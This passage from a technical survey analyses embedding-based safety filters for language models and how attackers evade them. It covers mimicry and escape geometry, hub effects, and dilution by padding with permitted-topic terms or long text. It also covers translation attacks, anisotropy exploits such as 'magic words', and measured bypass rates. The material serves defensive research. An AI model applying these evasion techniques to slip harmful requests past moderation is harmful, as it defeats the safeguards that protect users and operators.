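A filter can also use similarity to find relevant examples and let a language model make the decision. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Meta. The system embeds the prompt and retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples from a library, each with a label and a short explanation. It then gives the prompt and examples to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained as a moderator. The model produces a single token, and the system uses the probability of "unsafe" as its score.

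The main benefit of retrieval was that the system could adapt to new data without retraining. Chen and colleagues trained the model on one collection of prompts for image generators and tested it on another. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and takes more account of false alarms than the AUC when harmful items are rare. The same language model without retrieval scored 0.17. Retrieval from the original library of 7,050 examples raised the score to 0.23, and adding 1,691 new examples raised it to 0.79. The new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the improvement shows how well the system learns a kind of content it has examples of, but not whether it would recognise a new kind.

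Chen and colleagues also swapped all the labels in the library, so that harmful examples were labeled safe and harmless ones unsafe. The system then flagged 99.5% of the harmless prompts it had previously passed, but it let through only 12.3% of the harmful prompts it had previously caught. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's earlier safety training. A mimicry attack that moved a prompt close to harmless examples would change what the model retrieves but might not change its decision. The experiment tests this only indirectly, because the prompts stayed the same.

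### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

In 2022, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion with an early and widely distributed embedding filter, a safety checker whose workings they did not document. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker computes a CLIP embedding of each finished image and compares it with the stored embeddings of 17 concepts. If the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The checker is a blocklist built from embeddings of words instead of example images, which works because CLIP can compare text with images. Rando and colleagues found that the 17 concepts all concerned sexual content, so the checker ignored violence.

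Several other methods now do much of the screening that embedding search once did. Class-RAG screens the prompt before the generator produces an image. Moderators such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which Ronchetti lists among current guardrails, are language models that accept images as well as text. Microsoft still offers embedding search for a narrower purpose, to customers who need to block particular images quickly during an incident.

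### Why developers use embedding filters

Embedding filters need little compute. LMQL's guide notes that this is true of comparing sentences even without a graphics processor. According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, a detector based on Galinkin and Sablotny's work can also run its embedding model on an ordinary processor, and always runs its classifier on one. Language models trained as moderators tend to be slower, though their speed varies widely. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites measurements of between 4 and 1,430 ms per turn for different guard models. Mindgard measured 126 ms and 455 ms for two NVIDIA moderators and 47 ms for kNNGuard, but tested each moderator only on the kinds of prompt that suited it.

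Reflex-Guard's developers claim a larger speed advantage, comparing their filter's latency with 255 ms for Llama Guard 2, an earlier moderation model from Meta. They took the 255 ms figure from other work and did not run both systems on the same hardware.

Ease of updating is the stronger argument for filters that store examples. When a new kind of attack appears, a developer can add a few examples of it instead of retraining a model. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to their library takes effect within minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining. Mindgard reports that kNNGuard processed its 100 examples in 8 seconds, while fine-tuning the same language model on 13,854 prompts took 7 hours. With that many examples, kNNGuard needed 7 minutes, so it was still about 60 times faster. A small trained classifier loses part of this advantage because the developer has to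 refit it, but refitting is far quicker than retraining a language model.

The main drawback is that the filter compresses the text before checking whether it is harmful. A moderation model can process a text together with a written policy and relate one part to another. NVIDIA, for example, sells a moderation model with four billion parameters that applies whatever safety policy the customer writes. An embedding doesn't change with the policy, so the customer has to express the policy through examples.

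Ronchetti measured this difference on the task of checking whether an answer agrees with the passage it is supposed to summarise or explain, which requires comparing two parts of a text. Votes based on text embeddings had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56, about the same as guessing, even when the embedding covered the whole text. Votes based on the activations of a language model given the instructions reached 0.99 on short texts. Many harmful requests can be detected without this kind of comparison, and embeddings did much better on them. But the danger of a completion can depend on whether its details are correct, and an embedding may barely reflect that.

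### How widely companies deploy similarity matching

Companies sell similarity matching mostly as an optional addition to other safeguards. According to Ronchetti, most guardrails in production are separate language models trained as classifiers, typically with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* describes the filter for its OpenAI service as an ensemble of classifiers that checks both prompts and completions. Customers can add their own categories in two ways, one of which is intended for new incidents and combines embedding search with a small classifier.

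The plain version is easiest to find in gateways. Kong's filter compares prompts directly with the customer's lists, and *Semantic Screening Guardrails* documents embedding-based screening for a second gateway, AISIX. Galinkin and Sablotny mention Vigil, an open-source tool that uses a vector database. They also saw growing interest from companies because the approach resembles security tools their staff already know. These sources don't show how many customers turn the feature on. Kong advises customers to combine its filter with other controls, partly because the same prompt can get different scores in different languages.

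NVIDIA has gone furthest in turning published embedding research into a product. Its model card for NemoGuard JailbreakDetect cites Galinkin and Sablotny's paper, and the container that customers download from NVIDIA includes an embedding model and a random forest. JailbreakDetect was the only model-based jailbreak detector in NeMo Guardrails when NVIDIA wrote the current documentation. It runs the trained classifier from that research on a prompt's embedding instead of comparing the prompt with stored examples.

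## The region an embedding filter lets through

For filters that compare a text with stored examples, simple geometry shows which embeddings get through. Embeddings scaled to length one all lie on a sphere. The points whose cosine similarity to a stored example is at least the threshold $\tau$ form a round cap centred on that example, much as the Arctic is a cap centred on the North Pole. A blocklist with harmful examples $s_1, \dots, s_N$ flags any text that lies in one of its $N$ caps, so its acceptance set is everything outside their union:

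$$A = \{x : \cos(\varphi(x), s_i) < \tau \text{ for every } i\}.$$

An allowlist accepts only texts inside such caps around harmless examples. Biggio and colleagues compared these two boundary shapes. A two-sided filter that labels each text by its nearest stored example needs no threshold, because its boundary runs halfway between neighboring harmful and harmless examples.

### Three filters on a circle

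The earlier two-dimensional example had a harmful text at 0 degrees and a harmless one at 90. Suppose the threshold is now a cosine of 0.85, or 31.8 degrees, and the attacker's text starts at the harmful example.

| Filter | Smallest turn | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 31.8° | escape |
| Two-sided | 45° | mimicry |
| Allowlist | 58.2° | mimicry |

A text's embedding can rotate in a vast number of directions in 384 dimensions, compared with only two on a circle. Rotating it 31.8 degrees in any direction takes it out of the blocklist's cap, but almost none of those directions lead to the allowlist's cap. A rotation in a random direction gets the text past the two-sided filter only after about 90 degrees, when the text resembles neither example. A cosine of 0.06 to the harmless example and 0.05 to the harmful one is enough, so passing the two-sided filter requires much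 weaker mimicry than passing the allowlist.

Adding harmful examples to a blocklist helps only in the directions they cover. If a second example lies 50 degrees from the first, a text whose embedding moves from the first toward the second has to move 81.8 degrees to leave both caps. A text that moves in the opposite direction still has to move only 31.8 degrees.

How easy each of the three filters is to evade, relative to the others, also depends on how far apart the examples are. Let $\theta$ be the threshold angle and $\alpha$ the angle between the harmful and the harmless example. The smallest turn that evades the filter is $\theta$ for the blocklist, $\alpha/2$ for the two-sided filter and $\alpha - \theta$ for the allowlist. The blocklist is the easiest to evade only if $\theta$ is less than $\alpha/2$. Suppose a harmless question about treating poisoning and a harmful one about causing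 it have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which is an angle of 18.2 degrees. A turn of 9.1 degrees would get the harmful question past the two-sided filter, and the allowlist would accept it unchanged.

### How much of the sphere a cap covers

In many dimensions, a cap is a tiny part of the sphere. This is because two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, as Lopez Fune (2026) derives in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. In $m$ dimensions, their cosine typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{m}$. For 384 dimensions that is about 0.05, so a cosine of 0.85 would be nearly 17 times the typical deviation.

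For large $m$, the share of the sphere inside a cap of angle $\theta$ is approximately

$$\frac{(\sin\theta)^{m-1}}{\cos\theta \, \sqrt{2\pi m}}.$$

At a threshold of 0.85, $\sin\theta$ is 0.527, so each extra dimension roughly halves the share.

| Dimensions | Share of the sphere in one cap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 20 | about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 384 | about $10^{-108}$ |

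A blocklist with $N$ examples covers at most $N$ times as much of the sphere as a single example. In 384 dimensions, a million examples would cover at most $10^{-102}$ of the sphere. In 20 dimensions, covering the whole sphere would take nearly two million caps even if they didn't overlap, and round caps have to overlap to leave no gaps. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 makes each cap in 20 dimensions about 380 times larger, but each still covers only 0.02% of the sphere.

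By this measure, a blocklist accepts almost all of the sphere and an allowlist accepts almost none of it. A two-sided filter with one blocked example and one allowed example accepts exactly half, in any number of dimensions.

### Texts do not fill the sphere

These shares describe points picked at random from the whole sphere. An attacker, however, has to write a text, and the embeddings of texts occupy a small, oddly shaped part of the sphere. Researchers describe the size of that part by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although locating a point on it takes three coordinates.

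Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of embeddings of 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia. Their method compares each text's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to its second-nearest. The more dimensions the data has, the closer the two distances tend to be. The models in the table take an instruction describing the task, and the estimate changes with the instruction.

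| Model | Numbers per embedding | Clustering | Judging similarity | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 11 | 38 | 32 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 13 | 34 | 51 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | 16 | 42 | 81 |
| mE5-large-inst | 1,024 | 17 | 35 | 37 |

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tested how many of an embedding's numbers each task needs. A classifier given only two of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 numbers averaged 76.3 over five tasks, including recognising toxic comments. A classifier given all 1,024 numbers from the older model E5-large averaged 75.7. Similarity and search lost accuracy sooner as numbers were removed, and a blocklist depends on that finer kind of comparison.

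For an attacker who rewords a single request, the variation around one text matters more than the variation across Wikipedia. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the variation around individual texts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The researchers had GPT-2 generate 3,000 variations of a text, embedded them with sentence-t5-base, and calculated that around 20 dimensions could reproduce the differences with little error, compared with the embedding's 768. With two newer language models, the number ranged from 4 to 32, depending on the model and how much randomness the researchers allowed.

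Twenty dimensions is therefore a more realistic basis for the calculation than 384, and it makes the cap's share about a hundred orders of magnitude larger. But this share still doesn't measure what an attacker faces. It depends on how the dimensions are counted. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* estimates, without allowing for curvature, that the whole cloud of embeddings from the small model all-MiniLM-L6 spreads across about 37% of its 384 dimensions. For that many dimensions, 142, the formula gives a share of about $2 \times 10^{-41}$. The formula also assumes that points spread evenly, whereas the variations of a text gather around the original, so a cap with a tiny share of the sphere may contain most of them.

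Most points outside the caps are also useless to an attacker. Many don't correspond to any text, and others correspond to recipes, football reports and poems, which the filter is supposed to let through. A blocklist could accept nearly the whole sphere and still be secure if every wording of a harmful request fell inside a cap. As with call sequences, security depends on how much the accepted region overlaps the goal set $M$.

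### One threshold, different strictness

The calculation also assumed that embeddings of unrelated texts are perpendicular on average. For many models they aren't, because all embeddings share a common direction. Researchers often call this unevenness anisotropy. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, measured cosines between different Wikipedia entries and between entries and their simplified versions. The table gives the averages and standard deviations. Its last two columns are estimates that assume the cosines follow a bell curve.

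| Model | Different entries | Entry and simplified version | Different entries above 0.7 | Simplified versions below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 92% | under 0.1% |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 63% | 0.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 37% | 0.6% |
| jina-embeddings-v2 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 2% | 4% |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | under 0.1% | 29% |

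A blocklist with a threshold of 0.7, the value in LMQL's guide, would be useless with sentence-t5-base, since a single stored example would flag most unrelated texts. With nomic-embed-text-v1, the same threshold would flag almost no unrelated texts. A threshold of 0.85 would suit sentence-t5-base much better, but with nomic-embed-text-v1 it would miss roughly 29% of the simplified versions. That estimate is rough because cosines can't exceed 1 and so don't quite follow a bell curve, and because simplified entries sometimes leave things out. It is still a better guide to how much a cap misses than the cap's share of the sphere. The people who wrote the simplified versions also weren't trying to evade a filter.

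Unevenness can reverse the order of the three filters. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.85 and the harmless example has a cosine typical of an unrelated text.

| Typical cosine | Angle between the examples | Blocklist | Two-sided | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 31.8° | 45° | 58.2° |
| 0.36 (nomic-embed-text-v1) | 68.9° | 31.8° | 34.4° | 37.1° |
| 0.71 (sentence-t5-base) | 44.8° | 31.8° | 22.4° | 13.0° |

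With sentence-t5-base, the allowlist becomes the easiest filter to evade, because its caps are wide compared with the distances between texts. Raising the threshold to 0.95 restores the original order, with turns of 18.2, 22.4 and 26.6 degrees. A developer who changes embedding models but keeps the old threshold may therefore get a filter with different weaknesses.

Unrelated texts can have similar embeddings partly because of a setting in contrastive training called the temperature. Many developers divide the cosine similarities in the loss formula by this number. Suppose a similar pair's cosine is 0.05 higher than a dissimilar pair's. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is 0.31, and training can still reduce it a good deal by pushing the dissimilar pair further apart. At 0.01, the loss is only 0.007, so pushing them further apart reduces it very little. Unrelated texts can then stay close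 together as long as related ones are slightly closer.

The model card for one such model, intfloat's *E5-large*, gives an expected cosine range of about 0.7 to 1.0 for this reason. In an online discussion, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, its developer adds that the lower temperature improved the ranking of results in preliminary experiments. The card for *bge-base-en* (2023), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 and recommends moving to version 1.5 for a more reasonable spread of scores. Both cards say that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute values. This advice suits a search engine, which only has to rank results, but a blocklist compares the absolute value with a threshold. For that purpose, BAAI advises choosing the threshold from one's own data.

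A high typical cosine doesn't by itself make a model bad at telling texts apart. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average cosine of random pairs depends mostly on where the mean embedding lies and very little on how the embeddings spread around it. Subtracting the mean from every embedding brings the average cosine to about zero without moving the embeddings relative to one another.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* separates the two effects in a comparison of 19 models. Random pairs had an average cosine of 0.02 for all-MiniLM-L6, 0.32 for BGE-base, 0.71 for multilingual-E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2. Yet multilingual-E5-large spreads its embeddings over many directions around their centre, and no simple alternative to cosine did noticeably better on models of that kind. In GPT-2, one of the 768 dimensions accounts for 41% of the variation, so it dominates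 every comparison. For GPT-2 and the eight other models with a similar problem, the rank correlation between cosine and human labels averaged 0.32, compared with 0.60 for the well-spread models. Comparing the order of the numbers in each vector instead of their values raised the average for those nine models by 0.05.

Most of the badly spread models were plain language models not trained to produce embeddings. This matters for filters such as kNNGuard, which compare a language model's internal activations. The small model all-MiniLM-L6, from the same family as the one several filters use, has neither problem.

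Liang and colleagues exploited the shared direction to bring the performance of embedding-based safeguards close to random guessing.

### Hubs

Some stored examples affect far more decisions than others. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while most points are neighbours of few or none. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that when all distances are nearly equal, a point slightly closer than the rest to the centre of the data is also slightly closer to almost everything, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of many points that have little to do with it.

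Lopez Fune finds hubs and unstable neighbours in simulated data, which isolates the effect of dimension but can't show how strong it is in real embeddings. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) measured hubness in text embeddings in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. They counted how often each text appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of the others and calculated the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few texts have very high counts. For four widely used embedding models, the skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old online discussions, but only about 2 on news articles and Yahoo Answers questions.

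The high figures may exaggerate the problem, because some of the skewness could come from duplicate texts rather than the geometry. 20 Newsgroups contains 268 blank texts. In one set of embeddings, ten of these each appeared in more than 100 lists of neighbours, while 252 appeared in none. Identical points would produce this pattern when a program looks for ten neighbours of each, because it would keep choosing the same ten. Dimension alone is also a poor explanation for skewness in embeddings of length one. When Nielsen and Hansen scaled simulated random points to length one, the skewness fell from 11.6 to 0.4 in the highest dimension they tried.

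They then transformed the embeddings to reduce hubness and classified each text by a vote of its neighbours. On 20 Newsgroups this removed 7% to 9% of the errors. For example, the error rate for all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 32.4% to 30.0%. It made almost no difference on the other two collections. The classes were topics, so the size of the effect on a harmfulness filter is unknown.

Hubs matter most for filters that take a vote among a text's nearest neighbours or retrieve the nearest examples. A harmless hub would count in favour of many texts it doesn't resemble, including some harmful ones, and a harmful hub would cause false positives. Examples that are never among a text's nearest neighbours would take up space without affecting any vote. A plain blocklist avoids this last problem because each example still covers its own cap, no matter how many others surround it. Checking a library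 for hubs and duplicates takes little compute, since it only requires comparing the stored vectors with a sample of ordinary traffic.

### How far a text must move to change a vote

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) examines how easily a small change to an item alters the vote of its neighbours. It defines the item's robustness radius as the distance to the closest point that gets a different label. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of neighbours $k$, this radius shrinks to zero as the collection grows wherever both labels occur at the same place, because examples with the opposite label turn up ever closer to the item.

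The vote can become as robust as the best possible classifier if $k$ grows at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{d\,n \log n},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples. With 10,000 examples in 384 dimensions, and ignoring a constant factor that the theory leaves open, this is about 5,900 neighbours, more than half the library. In 20 dimensions it is still about 1,400. The votes that Galinkin and Sablotny tested used one or ten neighbours, and the one in Reflex-Guard used five. Whether $k$ really has to be so large is an open question.

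A single neighbour can be enough if examples with opposite labels lie far apart. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest deleting examples until they do, while keeping those whose label and surroundings are clear. In their experiments this worked at least about as well as an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. But in a content filter, it would remove the examples closest to the other class, which help the filter distinguish a toxicology question from a request for poison.

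The theorem about small $k$ probably describes text filters reasonably well in one respect, because harmful and harmless requests on the same subject lie close together. But it assumes that the attacker can move an item to any nearby point, while a writer can only reach points that are embeddings of some text. The nearest point with the opposite label may belong to a text that no longer asks for anything harmful.

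Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, calculates the necessary change more directly and mentions the detection of forbidden uploads on social networks as an application. Suppose a stored example is the $k_x$-th nearest to some text and the attacker wants it to be the $k_t$-th nearest. As a share of the distance between them, the required move is typically about

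$$1 - \left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the intrinsic dimension around the text. To bring a harmless example from 100th place into the ten nearest, the attacker has to cover 37% of the distance if $\ell$ is 5, 11% if it is 20 and 6% if it is 40. The formula gives a typical value and not a guarantee. An earlier paper had presented it as a move that always succeeds, which Furon shows to be wrong.

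This result has some support from text. Furon tested the theory on six collections, including two of a billion web-search vectors each, and the predictions fitted well. The search vectors had only 100 numbers each, and their intrinsic dimension was often below 5, compared with more than 30 for many images, so their neighbours were harder to change. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated intrinsic dimensions of 11 to 81 for larger models, which suggests that the neighbours of a modern embedding are easier to change, though these estimates came from a different method and far fewer texts. An attacker would usually need to bring in several new harmless neighbours at once, because one rarely decides a vote of ten.

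Filters that train a classifier on embeddings have no neighbours for an attacker to change, but the gap between intrinsic and full dimension may affect them too. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) distinguish changes along the surface on which the data lies from changes that leave it. Because the data lies on the surface, training does little to constrain how a classifier treats points off it. They prove for small neural networks that the wider the gap, the smaller the off-surface change needed to cause an error. If the attacker can alter every number in the input, the change needed to each one shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

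Text embeddings have a wide gap of this kind, since ordinary writing lies near a surface of around 20 to 80 dimensions in a space of hundreds or thousands. However, Haldar and colleagues motivate their theory with images, where an attacker can change each pixel and so leave the surface in any direction. The result applies to text only to the extent that strings of words have embeddings off that surface. The theorem doesn't show how many such strings exist or whether any would still make a usable request.

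## Keeping the harmful meaning while the embedding changes

A filter's geometry determines which embeddings get through. An attacker also needs a text that has one of those embeddings and is still harmful. Wagner and Soto's condition for call sequences covers both requirements if we redefine its two sets.

For a prompt filter, let the goal set $M$ contain every text that the target model (the language model behind the filter) still interprets as the harmful request. For a completion filter, let $M$ contain every text that still serves the reader's harmful purpose. The acceptance set $A$ is again everything the filter lets through. A disguised text exists if and only if $A \cap M \neq \varnothing$.

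For prompts, $M$ depends on the target model. A request too garbled for a weak model to understand is outside $M$ for that model but may be inside it for a stronger one. Upgrading the model can therefore create an overlap even if the filter stays the same. For Wagner and Soto's attackers, $M$ was fixed because the operating system gave every call a fixed effect.

### What a perfect embedding would achieve

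Suppose an embedding tracks harmful use perfectly, with all texts that serve the same harmful use within 20 degrees of one another and every harmless text at least 40 degrees from every harmful one. The developer stores one example of each harmful use and flags anything within 30 degrees of an example. The filter then flags every member of $M$ and no harmless text, so $A \cap M$ is empty.

More generally, a blocklist with stored examples $S$ works perfectly if some angle $\theta$ satisfies

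$$\min_{s \in S} \angle(\varphi(x), s) \leq \theta \;\text{ for every } x \in M, \qquad \min_{s \in S} \angle(\varphi(x), s) > \theta \;\text{ for every harmless } x.$$

A harmful wording can evade detection only if it lies too far from every stored example, either because nobody stored a suitable one or because nearby harmless texts prevent the developer from raising $\theta$. An embedding that met the condition would already capture what a text is for, which is the hard part of the problem. The argument is still useful because it reduces the question of evasion to what real embeddings fail to capture.

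*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that an embedding's dimension limits which sets of documents a search can return. For example, if each document and query is a single number and documents are ranked by the product of the two, only the document with the largest or smallest number can rank first. This limit matters little to a filter that only classifies content as harmful or harmless, because one number measuring harm would be enough. It could matter to a system like Class-RAG, which has to retrieve particular combinations of examples.

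*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) adds that a training method may be unable to find good vectors even when they exist. Its proof covers learners that use only aggregate statistics of the training data, which includes gradient-based training under certain conditions. The result is worst-case, so it leaves open how hard harmful use is to learn.

### Topic and intent

Developers train most embedding models on search queries, paraphrases and pairs of sentences that imply or contradict each other. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Text Embeddings Should Capture Implicit Semantics, Not Just Surface Meaning* that this training rewards a model for capturing a text's topic and literal content, but hardly at all for capturing the writer's intent. They tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets about implied meaning, political stance, bias and hate speech without openly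 hateful words, and compared them with a baseline that only recorded which tokens a text contains. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Representation | Implied meaning | Implicit hate speech | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.5 | 27.5 | 44.8 |
| Tokens only | 56.5 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| BGE-Base | 65.0 | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| E5-Mistral | 78.1 | 63.9 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI-Large | 76.0 | 67.1 | 75.0 |

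Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best models barely improve on the baseline. That is fair for BGE-Base, which belongs to the same family as the even smaller model in Reflex-Guard, but it understates the gains of the larger models, which average about 13 points overall and about 20 on implied meaning. However, no model gained more than 7.5 points on implicit hate speech, which is the closest of the seven datasets to what a filter has to detect. None of the datasets contains requests for harmful help, so the evidence about filters is indirect.

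Reflex-Guard catches about 96% of harmful prompts with a small embedding model. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the result above if topic and typical phrasing are good clues to intent in ordinary traffic. An attacker can make those clues misleading, just as an attacker could with the fonts that PDFrate treated as a sign of a harmless file.

Developers can train a classifier on intent directly. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes language models that write a short summary of the user's goal along with a verdict. Their instructions distinguish prompts that are about a sensitive topic, and are usually safe, from prompts that promote or enable it. The paper reports that this training improves safety classification, but the method applies to models that generate text, not to embeddings.

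An embedding that records topic but not intent resembles stide, which recorded the names of system calls but not their arguments. The analogy fails when the attacker adds material. Adding semantic no-ops left an attack intact because the operating system carried out each call separately. A language model interprets all the words of a prompt together, so an added sentence can turn a request into a question about fiction, or into one the model answers harmlessly. The text is then no longer in $M$, so the attacker gains nothing by getting it into $A$.

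### Adding words from a permitted subject

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) measured how far a few added words move an embedding in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*. They built filters for a chatbot that answers questions about Japanese export controls and should refuse everything else. They trained the filters on 86 questions about export controls and 86 other questions.

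One filter was a linear SVM trained on both groups. The other was an allowlist that refused any question whose cosine similarity to the centroid of the 86 permitted questions fell below a threshold.

The researchers took 336 questions that the chatbot should refuse, some of them dangerous, and put one to five random export-control terms in front of each. The table shows the share that each filter still refused.

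| Embedding model | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| Japanese BERT | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is much more robust than the SVM. They attribute this to random terms diluting a question and pushing it away from the tight cluster of permitted ones. The table supports their conclusion only for bge-multilingual-gemma2. With each of the other four models, the SVM refused more of these questions than the centroid did, however many terms were added.

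Even the 100% needs caution, because all 86 permitted questions went into training and the paper gives no refusal rate for new ones. The centroid may have reached that score with a threshold that also blocks legitimate users. The researchers also didn't check whether a language model would still answer the original question after the terms were added, though a few technical words at the start probably wouldn't prevent it. The clearest finding is that five words chosen without any knowledge of the filter got a large share of questions past nine of the ten combinations.

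### One vector for a long text

An embedding has the same number of entries for a sentence as for a chapter. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves that averaging sentences with different meanings moves the result away from each of them. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a document whose vector is the plain average of $n$ passage vectors. If every two passages have cosine similarity $c$, the cosine between the document and any one of its passages is

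$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n}}.$$

With 16 unrelated passages and $c = 0$, the cosine is 0.25, far below any plausible threshold. With $c = 0.71$, the typical value for sentence-t5-base, it is 0.85. But a document of 16 harmless passages would have a cosine of 0.83 to the same harmful passage, so a blocklist would have to separate the two documents by a difference of 0.02.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, measured the loss in document search. They define an evidence dilution index,

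$$\text{EDI} = \frac{m - s}{m - \bar a},$$

where $m$ is the similarity between the query and the best-matching chunk of a document, $\bar a$ is the average over all chunks and $s$ is the similarity for the document as a whole. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The index is 0 if the document matches as well as its best chunk and 1 if it matches only as well as the average one. With $m = 0.8$, $\bar a = 0.4$ and $s = 0.5$, it is 0.75.

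One test measured how often a search ranked the document containing a single hidden fact first. With documents longer than 4,000 tokens, a seven-billion-parameter embedding model did this 23% of the time. Embedding each chunk of 1,024 tokens separately and averaging the results raised this to 74%. This suggests that much of the dilution happens inside the model, before any averaging of chunks. On average across all the tests, chunks of 128 tokens did slightly worse than no chunking, apparently because they contained too little context.

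A passage's position also affects how well a document's embedding represents it. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles in many different orders and compared the embedding of the whole with those of the separate articles. In both models they tested, the first article was the best represented. A later position reduced representation less for English articles than for German ones. A harmful passage may therefore affect a filter's score less when it is placed after other text.

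Reverse mimicry, which hides a small malicious part in a harmless PDF file, exploits the same kind of dilution. A PDF reader runs the hidden part whatever surrounds it, whereas a language model may treat a harmful passage in a long prompt as material to summarise instead of a request to fulfil. The analogy is closer for completions, because a person can skip the harmless paragraphs and use the rest, so those paragraphs are true no-ops for the reader.

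### Languages that do not line up

Translation changes the words of a request but keeps its meaning. In the blending attacks on PAYL, the attacker had to send a decoder along with the re-encoded bytes, but a multilingual model can process a translated request without one. The translation stays in $M$ as long as the model handles the language well enough, so the filter needs an embedding model that places the original and the translation close together.

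Many embedding models don't closely align text that has the same meaning in different languages. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) finds strong alignment only in models trained on translated pairs or similarity judgments. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) reports severe misalignment in existing models and describes further training that reduces it.

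A trained classifier can partly make up for poor alignment. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses. The filter feeds OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeddings to a small network. Almost none of its 26,207 training texts were written entirely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. On a local test, its F1 score was 88 for Singlish (Singapore's mixed form of English), between 78 and 88 for Chinese and Malay, and 67 for Tamil.

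Tan and colleagues also tried two other embedding models that had similar or higher cosine similarity between languages, but classifiers built on them did worse. Unlike a blocklist that compares raw cosines, a classifier can learn to ignore the embedding directions in which languages differ.

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* tested such a blocklist, which held 13,811 English jailbreaks and other unsafe prompts. The tests used three embedding models and four collections of prompts, in English and in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations from two programs. The table shows how many harmful prompts the blocklist caught with the embedding model bge-m3 when it was allowed to flag at most about 1% of harmless prompts.

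| Test prompts | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the collection that supplied the stored examples | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| A second prompt-injection collection, mostly standard templates | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, with varied harmful behaviours | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, the most varied collection | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

Translation hurt the blocklist much less than a change in content did. On Aegis 2.0, the blocklist missed about 95% of harmful prompts in every language, so better alignment between languages would not have fixed it. Its mediocre result on the first collection is more surprising, because the stored examples came from the same source. Some harmless prompts there must also lie close to stored examples, which forces the similarity threshold up.

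The choice of embedding model mattered most under this strict limit. For one set of Chinese translations from the first collection, bge-m3 and multilingual-e5-large had fairly similar AUCs of 0.78 and 0.73, but at a 1% false positive rate, bge-m3 caught 21.6% of the harmful prompts while multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%.

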